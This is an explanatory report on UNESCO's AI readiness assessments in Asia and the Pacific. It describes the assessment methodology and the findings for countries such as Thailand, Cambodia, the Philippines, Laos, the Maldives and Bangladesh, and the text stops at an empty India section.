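# UNESCO's AI readiness assessments in Asia and the Pacific, 2023–2025

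## What is a UNESCO AI readiness assessment, and how is one carried out?

A UNESCO AI readiness assessment is a study of how well a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure would let its government hold AI to a set of ethical standards. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, supplies the questionnaire and some of the expertise. A team in the country gathers the answers, discusses them with officials, companies, academics and civil society, and writes a country report with recommendations to the government. UNESCO (2025) reported in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology that the work was under way in more than 70 countries by November 2025.

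### From the Recommendation to the questionnaire

The standards come from UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), a non-binding text. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, commissioned it in November 2019 and adopted it in Paris two years later. The Recommendation starts from values such as human rights, human dignity and environmental sustainability, derives principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy from them, and then sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas.

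The assessments arose from the difficulty member states expected in putting the Recommendation into practice. Yi Sang-wook (2024), a philosopher at Hanyang University, reports in an issue brief for the Korean National Commission for UNESCO that many states agreed with the draft but told UNESCO they lacked the administrative capacity or money to act on it. Some could not judge how to translate its principles into national policy. Paragraph 49 of the Recommendation therefore commits UNESCO to develop a method that "interested" states can voluntarily use to find out where they stand "at specific moments of their readiness trajectory".

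UNESCO's staff drafted the method, and more than 20 outside experts revised it in five sub-groups, one for each part of the questionnaire. UNESCO launched it on 13 December 2022 in Prague, at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, and published it in 2023 as the *Readiness Assessment Methodology*, or RAM. UNESCO launched a companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, on the same day as the RAM. It covers a single AI system, whereas the RAM covers a whole country.

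### What the questionnaire covers

The RAM opens with five general questions. One is whether the government tells people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services. The rest of the questionnaire has five parts, which UNESCO calls dimensions. In each, the team must answer some questions in words and provide figures, most of which it can copy from existing datasets.

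| Dimension | A question answered in words | A figure from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Does the country have a data protection law, and does it let people delete their data? | Score on the Open Data Inventory, which rates official statistics |
| Social and cultural | Is there online material to train AI systems in the country's indigenous languages? | Gap between women's and men's internet use (International Telecommunication Union, where available) |
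| Scientific and educational | Is there a law or policy on training teachers to teach AI ethics? | AI publications per person (OECD) |
| Economic | Does the country have a strategy for AI's effect on the labour market? | Spread of AI skills across occupations (Stanford AI Index) |
| Technical and infrastructural | Does the country take part in setting AI standards? | Scores for the quality of national statistics (World Bank) |

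The share of questions that call for a written answer varies a good deal between dimensions. Nearly all the questions in the legal dimension do, while the economic dimension has only one main question of this kind, on the labour market.

Most of the written questions have follow-ups. A country with a national AI strategy answers ten, including whether the strategy has a budget, whether it refers to human rights and whether a diverse team wrote it. Almost every set of follow-ups includes whether anyone has assessed if the law or policy works. Without that question, a government could score well simply by having adopted laws and policies. UNESCO also tells teams to add details that the questionnaire doesn't cover and to identify the specific obstacle behind each gap, since a shortage of money and a political dispute need different remedies.

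### The process, step by step

UNESCO provides an example work plan that each country can adapt. A country joins the process at its own request or after talks with UNESCO's field offices. UNESCO then seeks high-level political backing, so that the assessors can deal freely with government agencies, and at the same time sets up a National Stakeholder Team. Ideally the team includes a UNESCO specialist from the region, the country's National Commission for UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI or digital policy, other ministries, academics, civil society and the private sector.

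A local consultant or partner organisation coordinates the team and combines its contributions. When funding is short, one consultant may serve several countries. Partners vary widely. India's was a law firm, Ikigai Law, which worked with the information technology ministry, according to The Mainstream's *India Undergoes AI Readiness Review Using UNESCO's Global Framework*.

The next step is a national launch, where officials declare their support, UNESCO trains the team, and everyone agrees on milestones. At a mid-term workshop, participants identify what is missing. If agencies have been slow to release data, this is the time to go back to the senior officials who backed the project. Near the end, the team presents a draft country report to a wider audience for comment and validation, and UNESCO introduces the Ethical Impact Assessment. The final report, with a roadmap of suggested reforms,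 goes to national stakeholders and onto UNESCO's online observatory. A country may later do a second assessment to measure its progress.

Thailand followed this plan closely. The launch on 4 December 2024 drew 168 people. Two feedback meetings, each covering some of the dimensions, followed in February and March 2025, with 114 and 89 participants, and more than 100 people attended a validation workshop on 6 May. The team also surveyed and interviewed over 30 institutions. The Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI) posted the finished report on 26 June 2025, less than seven months after the launch. UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) proposes repeating the assessment once the current national AI strategy ends in 2027.

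### From a question to a recommendation: Thai procurement

In the legal dimension, for example, UNESCO asks whether the country has laws or policies on government purchases of AI systems or products that contain AI. It then asks about any special approval process and any list of certified vendors. If there is such a list, the team must find out whether certification is compulsory and whether it covers ethics as well as technical quality.

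UNESCO's Thai report answers most of these questions. A 2023 ministerial regulation speeds up procurement of certain digital products whose suppliers register with the Digital Economy Promotion Agency. Certification is voluntary and purely technical. Any agency that wants to spend more than 100 million baht of the national budget on a computer system also needs the consent of a government committee, but the committee considers only technical feasibility and financial efficiency. The assessors concluded that Thai procurement law requires no ethical or human rights screening of the AI systems that government services use, and that agencies have no clear guidelines on buying AI.

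The assessors recommend AI procurement guidelines, citing the United Kingdom as a model, and suggest aligning them with the Ethical Impact Assessment. They argue that the lack of guidelines has already increased the use of opaque systems in public services, but they give no figures or examples.

The assessors also gave the recommendation a low priority and a timeline of 2025 to 2030, without explaining why. They gave a high priority and a 2026 deadline to a national framework for assessing AI risks, which they say could be built into procurement. Some screening could therefore start earlier. Still, the list of recommendations alone does not show how little was in place.

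### No score and no ranking

The RAM has no formula for combining the answers into an overall score. A country report instead describes strengths and gaps in each dimension, and UNESCO states that the aim is not to rank countries. In the same document, UNESCO also promises "comparative information" from which countries can learn, and says it may be possible to compare them on particular topics. These aims are compatible in principle but in tension in practice. For example, where a standard dataset omits a country, UNESCO lets the team use local figures "even if not fully comparable", which improves the account of that country but makes it harder to compare with others.

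Ranked indices instead give each country a single score. Thailand scored 66.2 out of 100 in the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by the consultancy Oxford Insights, and ranked third in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to AITIF's *Thailand's AI Report Card* on a Thai government website. Such a score is easy to track from year to year, but it can hide problems such as missing data. Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*, found that the index's 2022 edition gave countries a zero for open data when the underlying source had no data on them. They argue for more qualitative, country-by-country work, which is roughly what the RAM is meant to provide.

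The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) runs a separate series of AI Landscape Assessments, 26 of which were completed between 2024 and 2026. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), based on all 26, also avoids rankings and aggregate scores, but it concentrates on what happens once AI is already entering public systems through purchases, vendors and infrastructure. The two agencies' work overlaps slightly. UNDP published the *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) on its website, but the assessment used UNESCO's framework.

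### How independent is the assessment?

The most obvious objection to the method is that governments help to assess themselves. UNESCO's plan puts an independent consultant or research organisation in charge, with the National Stakeholder Team in support. In Thailand, two state bodies led the assessment, the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC) and its parent, the National Science and Technology Development Agency. They acted for the secretariat team of the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation, and their role included gathering the data. The assessment covered the national AI strategy, which the ministry had co-written, and the National AI Committee. The prime minister chairs the committee, and the ministry's permanent secretary is one of its two secretaries.

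Other organisations provided some counterweight. The European Union funded the work, UNESCO staff advised, and TDRI, a policy research institute, handled much of the consultation and drafted recommendations. The findings in UNESCO's Thai report also don't look especially lenient. The assessors complain that the government's annual reports on its AI strategy don't analyse the strategy's limitations in detail, and that the private sector has too few seats on the National AI Committee.

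The recommendations are milder than the findings. To fix the weak evaluation of the strategy, the assessors suggest that the National AI Committee, which oversees the strategy, could also take the main responsibility for evaluating it. A right to object to automated decisions and the procurement guidelines both received a low priority, while incentives for data-centre investment received a high one. One would expect a government's influence to show more in the recommendations than in the description of the gaps, but it is impossible to tell whether the state's role produced these choices, because an outside body might have ranked the recommendations in the same way.

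UNESCO works this way for practical reasons. Ministries hold much of the information, and a team without political backing may never get it. The roadmap is also meant to reflect the country's priorities, on the view that a government is more likely to act on a plan it helped write. Budgets vary, so UNESCO adapts the process to the money available.

When Yi wrote in August 2024, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had not taken part in the assessment. He suggests that countries with developed AI policies may find it unnecessary, or even a nuisance, because its conclusions could contradict their own strategies. A stricter assessment would probably deter more governments than the present one.

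The remaining safeguards mostly operate after an assessment or alongside it. UNESCO cites open publication of the reports, "global peer review" at the 2025 Global Forum, and a network of more than 100 AI ethics experts who can help national teams. Publication seems the most useful of these because it lets anyone check the findings, as long as the underlying evidence is sound.

### Old figures and missing answers

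Some of that evidence is old or inconsistently dated. The questionnaire directs teams to sources that were already ageing when it was published, such as school test results from 2018 and a gender gap report from 2021. The Thai assessors, working in 2024 and 2025, used an open-data score from 2022 and patent figures from a 2020 source. They also say twice that Thailand spent 1.21 percent of GDP on research and development, but date the figure to 2021 in one place and 2024 in the other.

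The cybersecurity indicator has a more serious problem. UNESCO directs teams to a ranking by Comparitech, a consumer technology website, which uses measures such as the share of phones infected with malware. The Thai assessors reported a mixed 2023 result from Comparitech, then a score of 99.22 on the International Telecommunication Union's 2024 index, seventh in the world, and called the change a "significant improvement". But the 2024 index rates laws, institutions and cooperation, and a country can do well on it even if many of its phones are infected, so the two results do not show a trend.

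Some questions are hard to answer. UNESCO asks what companies spend on AI services as a share of intermediate consumption, meaning the goods and services that firms use up in production. The question refers to industry code 62, which a footnote defines as securities and commodity brokers, but a few lines later the same code means computer programming. The Thai assessors gave no such share and instead cited two surveys, one by a Thai government agency on how many organisations use AI and one by Cisco, which sells networking equipment, on how much of their IT budgets organisations spend on AI.

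UNESCO lets teams leave questions blank as long as they cover every category. This is reasonable for countries with limited statistics, and better than entering a zero. However, a chapter that looks complete may rely on substitutes for missing data, and readers have to check the footnotes to find out.

### Generative AI

UNESCO launched the RAM weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No question in the 2023 questionnaire mentions generative AI, language models or foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). UNESCO dealt with these in a separate short paper in June 2023, as Yi notes. Several questions cover related issues, including whether people must be told they are interacting with an AI system and whether there is a policy on AI's effect on misinformation in social media. The questionnaire does not cover copyright, which governs much of the material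 such models are trained on.

The Thai assessors filled part of the gap. UNESCO's Thai report describes national guidelines on generative AI for organisations and notes that Thai copyright law leaves it unclear whether training a model falls under an existing exception. UNESCO encourages such additions, but the questionnaire doesn't require them, so a team could answer every question and barely mention chatbots.

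In its November 2025 submission, UNESCO listed "refining the methodology" among the tasks of a project funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It does not appear to have published a revised questionnaire since, though it has continued to start new assessments, most recently in Kazakhstan (AI Spectrum India, *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*, 2026). The International Telecommunication Union had released a second edition of its own 2024 readiness framework by January 2026 (CADE, *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework*, 2026).

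## What did the assessments in Southeast Asia find, and what followed?

Six Southeast Asian countries have published country reports, the first in February 2025 and the latest in January 2026.

| Country | Start | Completion | Publication | Ministry or department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 27 May 2024 | 4 October 2024 | February 2025 | Communications and Informatics |
| Thailand | 4 December 2024 | May–June 2025 | 26 June 2025 | Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation |
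| Cambodia | 12 November 2024 | April–July 2025 | By 3 July 2025 | Post and Telecommunications |
| Vietnam | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 27 October 2025 | Science and Technology |
| Philippines | November 2023 | Late 2024 (text written) | 28 November 2025 | Science and Technology |
| Laos | January 2025 | 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Technology and Communications |

In the Philippines, UNESCO led the assessment and the science department received the result. For Vietnam and Laos, the ministry listed is the one that took part in the launch.

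UNESCO's reported count in June 2025 was seven of the ten states then in ASEAN. Five of the six countries above had certainly started by then, and Vietnam very probably had, since its report came out four months later. The seventh is unconfirmed. It would have to be Brunei, Malaysia, Myanmar or Singapore, though Singapore had not taken part by August 2024. *Lao PDR sets course for National AI Strategy* (2026), from the Lao state news agency KPL, gives a later figure of eight countries in Southeast Asia. But that figure covers all users of "UNESCO's tools", which could include the Ethical Impact Assessment, and the region also includes Timor-Leste, which was outside ASEAN in June 2025.

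### Indonesia

UNESCO launched the Indonesian assessment in Jakarta on 27 May 2024, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country’s AI Readiness*. Its partner was the communications ministry (Green Network, *UNESCO dan Kominfo Luncurkan Alat Ukur Kesiapan Penerapan AI*, 2024). The handover followed on 4 October (OpenGov Asia, *AI Readiness*, 2024), and UNESCO (2024) announced that Indonesia was the first country in Southeast Asia to finish. The report came out four months after the handover, in the week of the Paris AI summit (The Jakarta Post, *Are we ready for AI research in Indonesia?*, 2025).

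The best-known finding of Indonesia's assessment is that the country will need 9 million more technology workers by 2030. The Jakarta Post's *RI struggles with regulatory, infrastructure gaps in AI adoption* (2025) attributes this figure to the assessment. The figure covers technology workers in general, so it gives little idea of how many AI specialists the country lacks. The same article describes gaps in regulation, uneven connectivity, and AI work scattered across government, universities and companies, though at least the point about connectivity appears to come from a different report.

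In June 2025, Irakli Khodeli, head of UNESCO's AI ethics unit, was optimistic about Indonesia despite its remaining capacity gaps, according to The Jakarta Post's *RI on course for ethical AI despite capacity gaps, UNESCO says* (2025). He was not a detached observer, because he had helped launch the assessment a year earlier while working in UNESCO's Jakarta office.

The assessment's effect on Indonesian policy is hard to trace, and its documented uses are mostly diplomatic. ANTARA's *Indonesia showcases readiness for AI at global summit in Paris* reports that the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, described Indonesia's experience at the summit, and that several governments, some of them in ASEAN, asked to hear more. At least four other ASEAN members had already begun their own assessments, so the presentation cannot have prompted those. In May 2026, RRI's *Indonesia Advances Ethical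 AI Readiness with UNESCO Framework* still described the method as a way to map preparedness in regulation, human resources and data governance.

### Thailand

The Thai assessors found a well-connected country with few binding rules for AI and no AI-specific law. Three agencies had issued non-binding ethics guidelines for different audiences, such as executives and researchers. The government was drafting an act to promote AI innovation, with provisions on risk assessment and compensation for harm. A separate bill on digital platforms had stalled by April 2025.

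Someone harmed by an AI system would therefore have to rely on general law. A 2008 act on unsafe products would help most, because the injured person doesn't have to prove fault, but it applies only if the system counts as a product. The assessors found no consolidated record of court cases involving AI misuse. They attributed this to limited use of AI and low public awareness of the available remedies.

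Data protection law is stronger, at least as written. The Personal Data Protection Act of 2019 lets people see, correct, delete and transfer their data, and withdraw their consent at any time. But it contains no explicit right to object to automated decisions. Public bodies also do not have to tell people when they use AI to make a decision, so a person refused a service might never learn that AI was involved.

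Complaints under the act rose from 204 to 616 in a year, and reports of data breaches rose from 175 to 355. The assessors suggest that awareness may be growing, although the rise in breach reports could equally reflect more breaches. They also cite a survey in which 87.8 percent of people had heard of the act and 3.72 percent understood it well.

Thailand's national AI strategy, which the cabinet approved in July 2022, requires an evaluation before each new phase. The second phase was due to begin in 2024 and extend the work beyond government, food and farming, and health. Thailand seems to have reached that phase without the required evaluation, with only its annual reports.

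UNESCO reports an estimated shortage of 80,000 AI professionals. About 18 percent of firms used AI and another 74 percent were preparing to, so the shortage is likely to grow even if many of those firms drop their plans. Technical staff make up only 0.5 percent of civil servants, and digital training in the public sector often leaves out ethics. The assessors also want spending on research and development to more than double, from 1.21 percent of GDP to 2.5 percent by 2030.

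More than 89 percent of Thais use the internet, and the assessors found little difference between men and women or between urban and rural areas. Computing capacity is weaker, with 0.59 certified data centres per million people, or roughly 40 in all, most of them in Bangkok. Capacity may soon grow, since investors applied in 2024 to put 240 billion baht into data centres and cloud services. This investment won't fix the other weaknesses the assessors found, including outdated and unlabelled government datasets and the lack of an established system for testing, auditing or certifying AI. Most government AI tools are also built in Central Thai, which disadvantages ethnic minorities.

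The recommendations fall into six groups. The legal ones include stronger safeguards for human rights, a risk assessment framework for high-risk systems and a national framework for sharing data. The assessors also recommend a proper way to evaluate the strategy, facilities for testing AI, ethics teaching from school to university, and a copyright exception for text and data mining. Some others are closer to industrial policy, such as letting private energy suppliers sell power directly to data centres.

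One follow-up project is explicitly linked to the assessment. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency, a state body, leads a project to turn the Recommendation's eleven policy areas into a national implementation plan, with a dashboard or similar tool to track progress. The assessors wrote that their findings would feed into its action plan. But the project ran in parallel with the assessment and did not arise from it, and a promise in the report is weaker evidence than a finished plan. The draft AI act was also under way before the report came out, so the published recommendations did not prompt it.

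### Cambodia

Cambodia had less in place, and its government wanted the assessment to help it write its first national AI strategy. The Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology, a public training and research institute, led the work with the post and telecommunications ministry and UNESCO. The assessment began on 12 November 2024, and more than 120 people reviewed the draft on 4 February 2025. It was due to finish in March, but UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report Cambodia* (2025) cites a government letter of 21 April, so the report was finished no earlier than that. Open Development Myanmar, an online data library, received a copy on 3 July and lists it as *Cambodia Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*.

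At that point Cambodia had no finished AI strategy and no law on data protection or access to information, though it was drafting all three. The draft data protection law follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and includes a right to object to data processing. However, it would bind only private bodies, so it would not cover a ministry that fed citizens' records into an AI system. This is a serious gap because the government is planning digital identities and health records for everyone. The assessors recommend that Cambodia enact the law, but only after examining how to protect people from the state's use of data.

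Cambodia had few resources for AI. It spent 0.09 percent of GDP on research and development in 2022, against an ASEAN average of about 0.84 percent. In a survey of 100 institutions, 11 percent had their own graphics processors, the chips used to train and run most AI models. Most of the institutions that had them were banks or other financial institutions. The assessors had no data for the questions on AI skills and jobs, and they reported the gap rather than use substitute data.

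A survey on generative AI found that 85.3 percent of 921 students at 20 universities had used it for their studies, and 74.5 percent of 476 lecturers had used it for teaching. The Cambodian government had only a few pilot projects, including a bot that reads Khmer text aloud.

The first recommendation is to finish the AI strategy and start carrying it out in 2025–2026. The assessors want it to have measurable targets, regular evaluation and public progress reports, because many countries publish AI plans but never carry them out. They also want each ministry to have a clear mandate. During the assessment, political tensions between ministries with overlapping roles sometimes delayed the collection of information.

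Before the report was out, a government letter of 21 April put the post ministry in charge of AI governance, the industry and science ministry in charge of research policy, and the education ministry in charge of AI education. The letter came eleven weeks after the February workshop, but UNESCO does not credit it to the assessment. The assessment is more clearly connected to the strategy, because informing it was a stated aim from the start. But the ministry was already on a second draft, which it had discussed with experts from the UN Economic and Social Commission for Asia and the Pacific.

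The report was a joint product. Its two forewords, one attributed to Cambodia's post minister and the other to a UNESCO official, have the same text, which ends by thanking the Government of Cambodia for its cooperation.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's report came out on 27 October 2025 at an event where the science and technology minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, spoke (Truong Dang, 2025). According to BIIA's *Viet Nam Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, the assessors found strong progress in AI governance and recommended integrating ethics more deeply into it so that AI remains inclusive, fair and human-centred, though the advice as summarised there could apply to almost any country.

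Vietnam has also moved from voluntary strategies towards a fuller legal framework for AI. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, published by Vietnam's chamber of commerce and industry (VCCI), describes the same transition in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Because these neighbours are making the same change, the fact that Vietnam's legislation came after UNESCO's assessment is not enough to show that UNESCO prompted it.

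### The Philippines

The Philippine assessment took the longest, and part of it was out of date by the time UNESCO handed it over. UNESCO held workshops in Manila, Cebu and Davao from November 2023 onwards but did not deliver the report until 28 November 2025, according to the Department of Science and Technology (DOST (2025)). The assessors had written it about a year earlier, according to a member of the country's National Innovation Council in Manila Bulletin's *Is PH ready for the AI gold rush?* (2025). At that time the trade and science departments each had their own AI strategy, but President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. approved a single national one on 20 May 2025 (Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. approves national AI strategy*).

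Other findings were less dated. The government spends 0.3 percent of GDP on research and development, and an estimated 91 percent of children in late primary school struggle to understand a text suited to their age. The assessors were more optimistic about jobs. They judged that AI is more likely to make workers more productive than to replace them in almost three-quarters of the jobs highly exposed to it. They also estimated that AI could add about 2.8 trillion pesos to GDP by 2030 if the country adopts it effectively. That would be difficult given the obstacles they list, which include "poor digital infrastructure, siloed policymaking, bureaucratic inertia", as quoted in BusinessWorld's *UNESCO* (2025).

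The launch produced a small disagreement about where the Philippines stands in Southeast Asia. Mark Manantan, the UNESCO expert who presented the findings, told BusinessWorld that the country was "kind of left behind", then softened this to slow but upward progress. The science secretary, Renato Solidum, placed it in the middle or slightly above. The assessment contains no ranking, so it can't show which of them is right.

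The assessors mainly recommended an inter-agency body, backed by an executive order, that would make departments align their AI programmes. They also proposed a national fund for AI research. VCCI found that no executive order or law had yet named a lead institution for AI, although the science department leads the national strategy in practice.

That department opened a national AI research centre on 26 February 2026, which Newsbytes.PH's *DOST activates NAICRI to anchor PH national AI strategy* (2026) describes as the institutional backbone of the strategy. A research centre is not a body that can make other departments cooperate. A National AI Implementation Task Force would come closer. The Private Sector Advisory Council, a business group that advises the president, proposed one in 2026 (Esguerra, *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce*). The economy and planning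 department was still finalising a governance framework that year (Inquirer, *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout*, 2026).

None of these steps has a documented link to the assessment. The Presidential Communications Office's *PBBM* attributes the strategy to the president's own directive and to consultations by the science department (DOST). Officials may have picked up ideas at UNESCO's workshops, which began well before the strategy, but DOST says only that the findings "can complement and support" it. DOST also plans to work with UNESCO on the Ethical Impact Assessment.

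### Laos

Laos began its assessment in January 2025 and launched the report on 27 January 2026 at a workshop with about 250 participants. The assessors found no laws on AI transparency, accountability or redress for people harmed by algorithms, although recent constitutional amendments mention AI. UNESCO's *LAO P.D.R. Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) also describes small university departments that rarely work together and a market dominated by foreign platforms.

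The assessors are particularly worried about language. Native Lao researchers have had too little part in building most of the datasets and software for processing Lao, so the resulting systems may poorly represent local dialects, norms and values. Cambodia has a similar shortage of language resources, but its digital academy has begun to build a national collection, with about 4,000 hours of audio and 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of Khmer text.

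A key recommendation for Laos is to create a National AI Council or give its role to existing coordination bodies, according to United Nations in Lao PDR's *Remarks at Capacity Building Programme on AI Governance*. The second option may suit Laos better, because a new council would need its own money and staff, and the assessors warn that budget shortfalls already threaten the country's online government services.

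The Lao government has credited the assessment more explicitly than the other governments have. It announced at the launch that its national AI strategy would draw on the findings, and the technology and communications minister, Santisouk Simmalavong, called the assessment "our strategic compass", KPL reported. As in Cambodia, officials were already drafting the strategy during the assessment, so the findings could shape its content but did not prompt it.

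About a month after the launch, Lao officials signed memoranda with Chinese company representatives in Vientiane. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Laos Advances AI Governance and National Health AI Initiatives* (2026) covers both the memoranda and the assessment, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other. The assessors had warned that continued reliance on foreign platforms could keep local developers from building their own skills, so whether the agreements help build those skills will depend largely on how far they involve Lao engineers.

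## How far did the assessments get in South Asia, Central Asia and the Pacific?

Outside Southeast Asia, UNESCO's assessments reached far fewer countries. By the end of 2025 only the Maldives and Bangladesh had published country reports, and no Pacific island state appears to have begun an assessment.

| Country | Status at the end of 2025 | Publication of the country report |
|---|---|---|
| Maldives | Complete | 31 July 2025 |
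| Bangladesh | Complete | 20 November 2025 |
| India | Consultations over, report still to come | 16 February 2026 |
| Uzbekistan | Results presented at a conference | None known |
| Kazakhstan | Not started (launch in 2026) | None yet |

### Maldives

The Maldives was the first country in South Asia to finish its assessment. A steering committee worked on the report for ten months, guided by UNESCO and supported by the National Centre for Information Technology (NCIT), a government agency, according to Plus' *Maldives Launches First Artificial Intelligence Readiness Report*. NCIT's head launched the report with Tim Curtis, UNESCO's director for South Asia.

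The assessors found near-universal mobile coverage in the Maldives but few rules for AI. The country had no AI law, and its data protection and cybersecurity bills were still drafts. Plus' *Maldives First in South Asia to Complete UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment* reports that it ranked 177th of 194 countries on the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index. The index rates laws and institutions, so the rank is better evidence of missing institutions than of frequent attacks.

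UNDP's separate study, *The State of Digital in the Maldives* (April 2025), supports the legal findings. Its researchers, several of them from the research organisation LIRNEasia, found that the data protection bill, the cybersecurity bill and the national AI masterplan were unfinished, and that the direction of the bills was unclear. They recommended open public consultation on the drafts. The study is only a partial check on UNESCO's because NCIT contributed to both.

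Maldivian researchers published seven AI papers in 2022, and no university in the country had a centre for AI ethics. Seven papers is low even for a population of about half a million, but one active research group could double that number in a year.

On the outer islands, 70 percent of schools lack adequate technical support, and many still use outdated hardware. UNDP's researchers described schools nationally more favourably. They found that access to devices was widespread and many teachers held Google certificates, though they also saw devices becoming obsolete. Both accounts could be right if the worst problems are far from the capital.

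A comparison of AI in South Asian education by Adhikari, Tamang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance and Readiness in Education and the Sustainable Development Goal 4*, gives more figures from the assessment. Only 12 percent of Maldivian teachers had received AI training. Among women, 95.5 percent use the internet, but very few study science or engineering. Adhikari and colleagues put women at 0.78 percent of graduates in these fields and men at 14.7 percent. These are more likely the shares of all female and all male graduates who took such degrees, since women's and men's shares of the same group would add up to 100 percent.

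The assessors' high-priority recommendations include policies against discrimination by AI systems, task forces for particular sectors, and public awareness campaigns. They also want the government to finish the AI masterplan planned for 2025 to 2035, which was still in development when the report came out. NCIT, which leads the work on the masterplan, also supported the assessment.

President Mohamed Muizzu has promised parliament bills on AI, cybersecurity, digital identity and digital transformation (Corporate Maldives' *Gov’t to Introduce AI Regulation Bill Alongside Digital Reform Package*). The announcement has no documented link to the assessment. The four bills do not include the data protection bill, which would fill one of the clearest gaps the assessors found.

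### Bangladesh

Bangladesh's government changed during its assessment. In July 2024 the government's Information and Communication Technology (ICT) Division held a national consultation in Dhaka with UNESCO and a2i, a public innovation programme, according to Bangla Outlook's *National consultation held to assess AI readiness of Bangladesh* (2024). An uprising that summer brought down the Awami League government, and an interim administration took over and finished the assessment. The draft, UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), dates from April 2025, and the ICT Division posted it online seven months before the final version.

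UNDP had a larger part in the Bangladesh assessment than in most. *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (Sultana, Samad and colleagues, 2026) cites the draft as an EU-funded collaboration with UNDP. UNDP also helped to organise the launch on 20 November 2025, and its website dates the report to 23 November.

The assessors found a strong base in digital government but unreliable internet and electricity outside Dhaka. They also reported shortages of high-performance computing and of specialists in AI, data protection and cybersecurity (BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025)). Internet use was 66.8 percent in cities and 29.7 percent in rural areas, according to figures Adhikari and colleagues took from the report. More than 75 percent of secondary schools had computers, but only 53 percent had internet access.

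Research looked healthier, with annual AI publications rising from 207 in 2013 to 1,998 in 2021. But school and university curricula for information technology had no dedicated content on AI or its ethics. Sultana and colleagues, citing an earlier UNESCO account, note that the government also did not tell people when AI systems made decisions about them.

Accounts of the report differ on public trust. The press release for the launch, published in The New Nation as *Nat’l AI based report launched*, describes high trust in the government's digital services. Zulkarin Jahangir, an assistant professor at North South University and a member of UNESCO's network of AI ethics experts, concludes from the same report that trust is declining (*How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?*). Both could be right if trust is high but falling.

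Personal data has leaked repeatedly from the national identity, health and education systems. Jahangir writes that, according to the assessment, no institution has meaningfully changed its procedures, staffing or oversight in response. If so, new rules would achieve little without better enforcement.

#### An independent look at universities and industry

Sultana and colleagues reached similar conclusions using different methods. They reviewed 35 university programmes in computing and related subjects and interviewed 59 people: 25 students, 9 lecturers and 25 industry workers. The five programmes they examined most closely had no dedicated course on AI ethics. Students described deriving algorithms by hand without ever training a model, partly because their departments had too few graphics processors.

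The interviews help explain why these gaps persist. One lecturer said that changing a syllabus requires several approvals, including from the University Grants Commission, and can take years. If so, the AI curriculum that UNESCO's assessors recommend developing could be out of date before anyone teaches it. Another lecturer said that older and more influential departments get priority for funding and space.

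A senior manager said a recent graduate at his company built an essay-scoring model for a government project using real student data without consent. The model put rural students at a disadvantage and leaked personal information, and the company lost a major contract. This is one anonymous account, but it shows how a gap in teaching can cause problems in public services.

The study has several weaknesses. The subtitle refers to perspectives from government, but the list of interviewees includes no officials, and Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers were harder to reach. Only 11 of the 59 interviewees were women. The researchers report about six hours of audio, but 59 interviews of at least 45 minutes each would last more than 44 hours. Either the figure is wrong or most of the evidence exists only in notes.

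The study is also not wholly separate from UNESCO. Jahangir co-wrote it, and the interview questions drew on UNESCO's guidance on AI skills for students and teachers. Still, the researchers gathered their own evidence, which supports the assessors' findings on computing and teaching. It is much less useful for checking whether the assessors judged the government correctly.

#### The draft AI policy

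Bangladesh has one of the more explicit links between its assessment and its AI policy. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, a government adviser, said that the draft national AI policy for 2026–2030 addresses risks identified in UNESCO's assessment, including gaps in data protection, cybersecurity and the exchange of data between systems (Hasan, in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*). But he said other laws and initiatives were also addressing many of these problems. Bangladesh had already drafted an AI policy in 2024, so the assessment did not start the process.

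The draft would ban social scoring and indiscriminate biometric surveillance. High-risk systems, such as those used in healthcare and credit decisions, would need an impact assessment and human oversight. Whoever deployed them would be liable for harm regardless of intent.

Wasif (2026), in *Bangladesh's AI Moment*, however, counts 15 priority actions in UNESCO's report and finds their relationship to Bangladesh's AI policy unclear. He objects more strongly that the agency that would coordinate the policy was not yet operating, and that the independent oversight committee needed an act of parliament that nobody had drafted. Bangladesh had also failed to carry out most of an earlier AI strategy.

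Wasif seems too harsh when he writes that the policy mentions AI in Bangla without a way of achieving it. Hasan describes plans for a national Bangla language model, shared graphics processors and an innovation fund of 2 to 2.5 billion taka through 2030. These are only plans, though, and an interim government made them shortly before the election of 12 February 2026.

UNESCO and the Bangladeshi government have already taken a smaller step, holding three days of training in June 2026 for senior officials, procurement staff and ministries' technology contacts. Bangla Outlook's *Bangladesh strengthens civil service capacity for ethical AI governance* (2026) links the course to a need for training that the assessment had identified. Three days cannot make up for a shortage of specialists, but including procurement staff was sensible because they help decide which systems the government buys.

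### India

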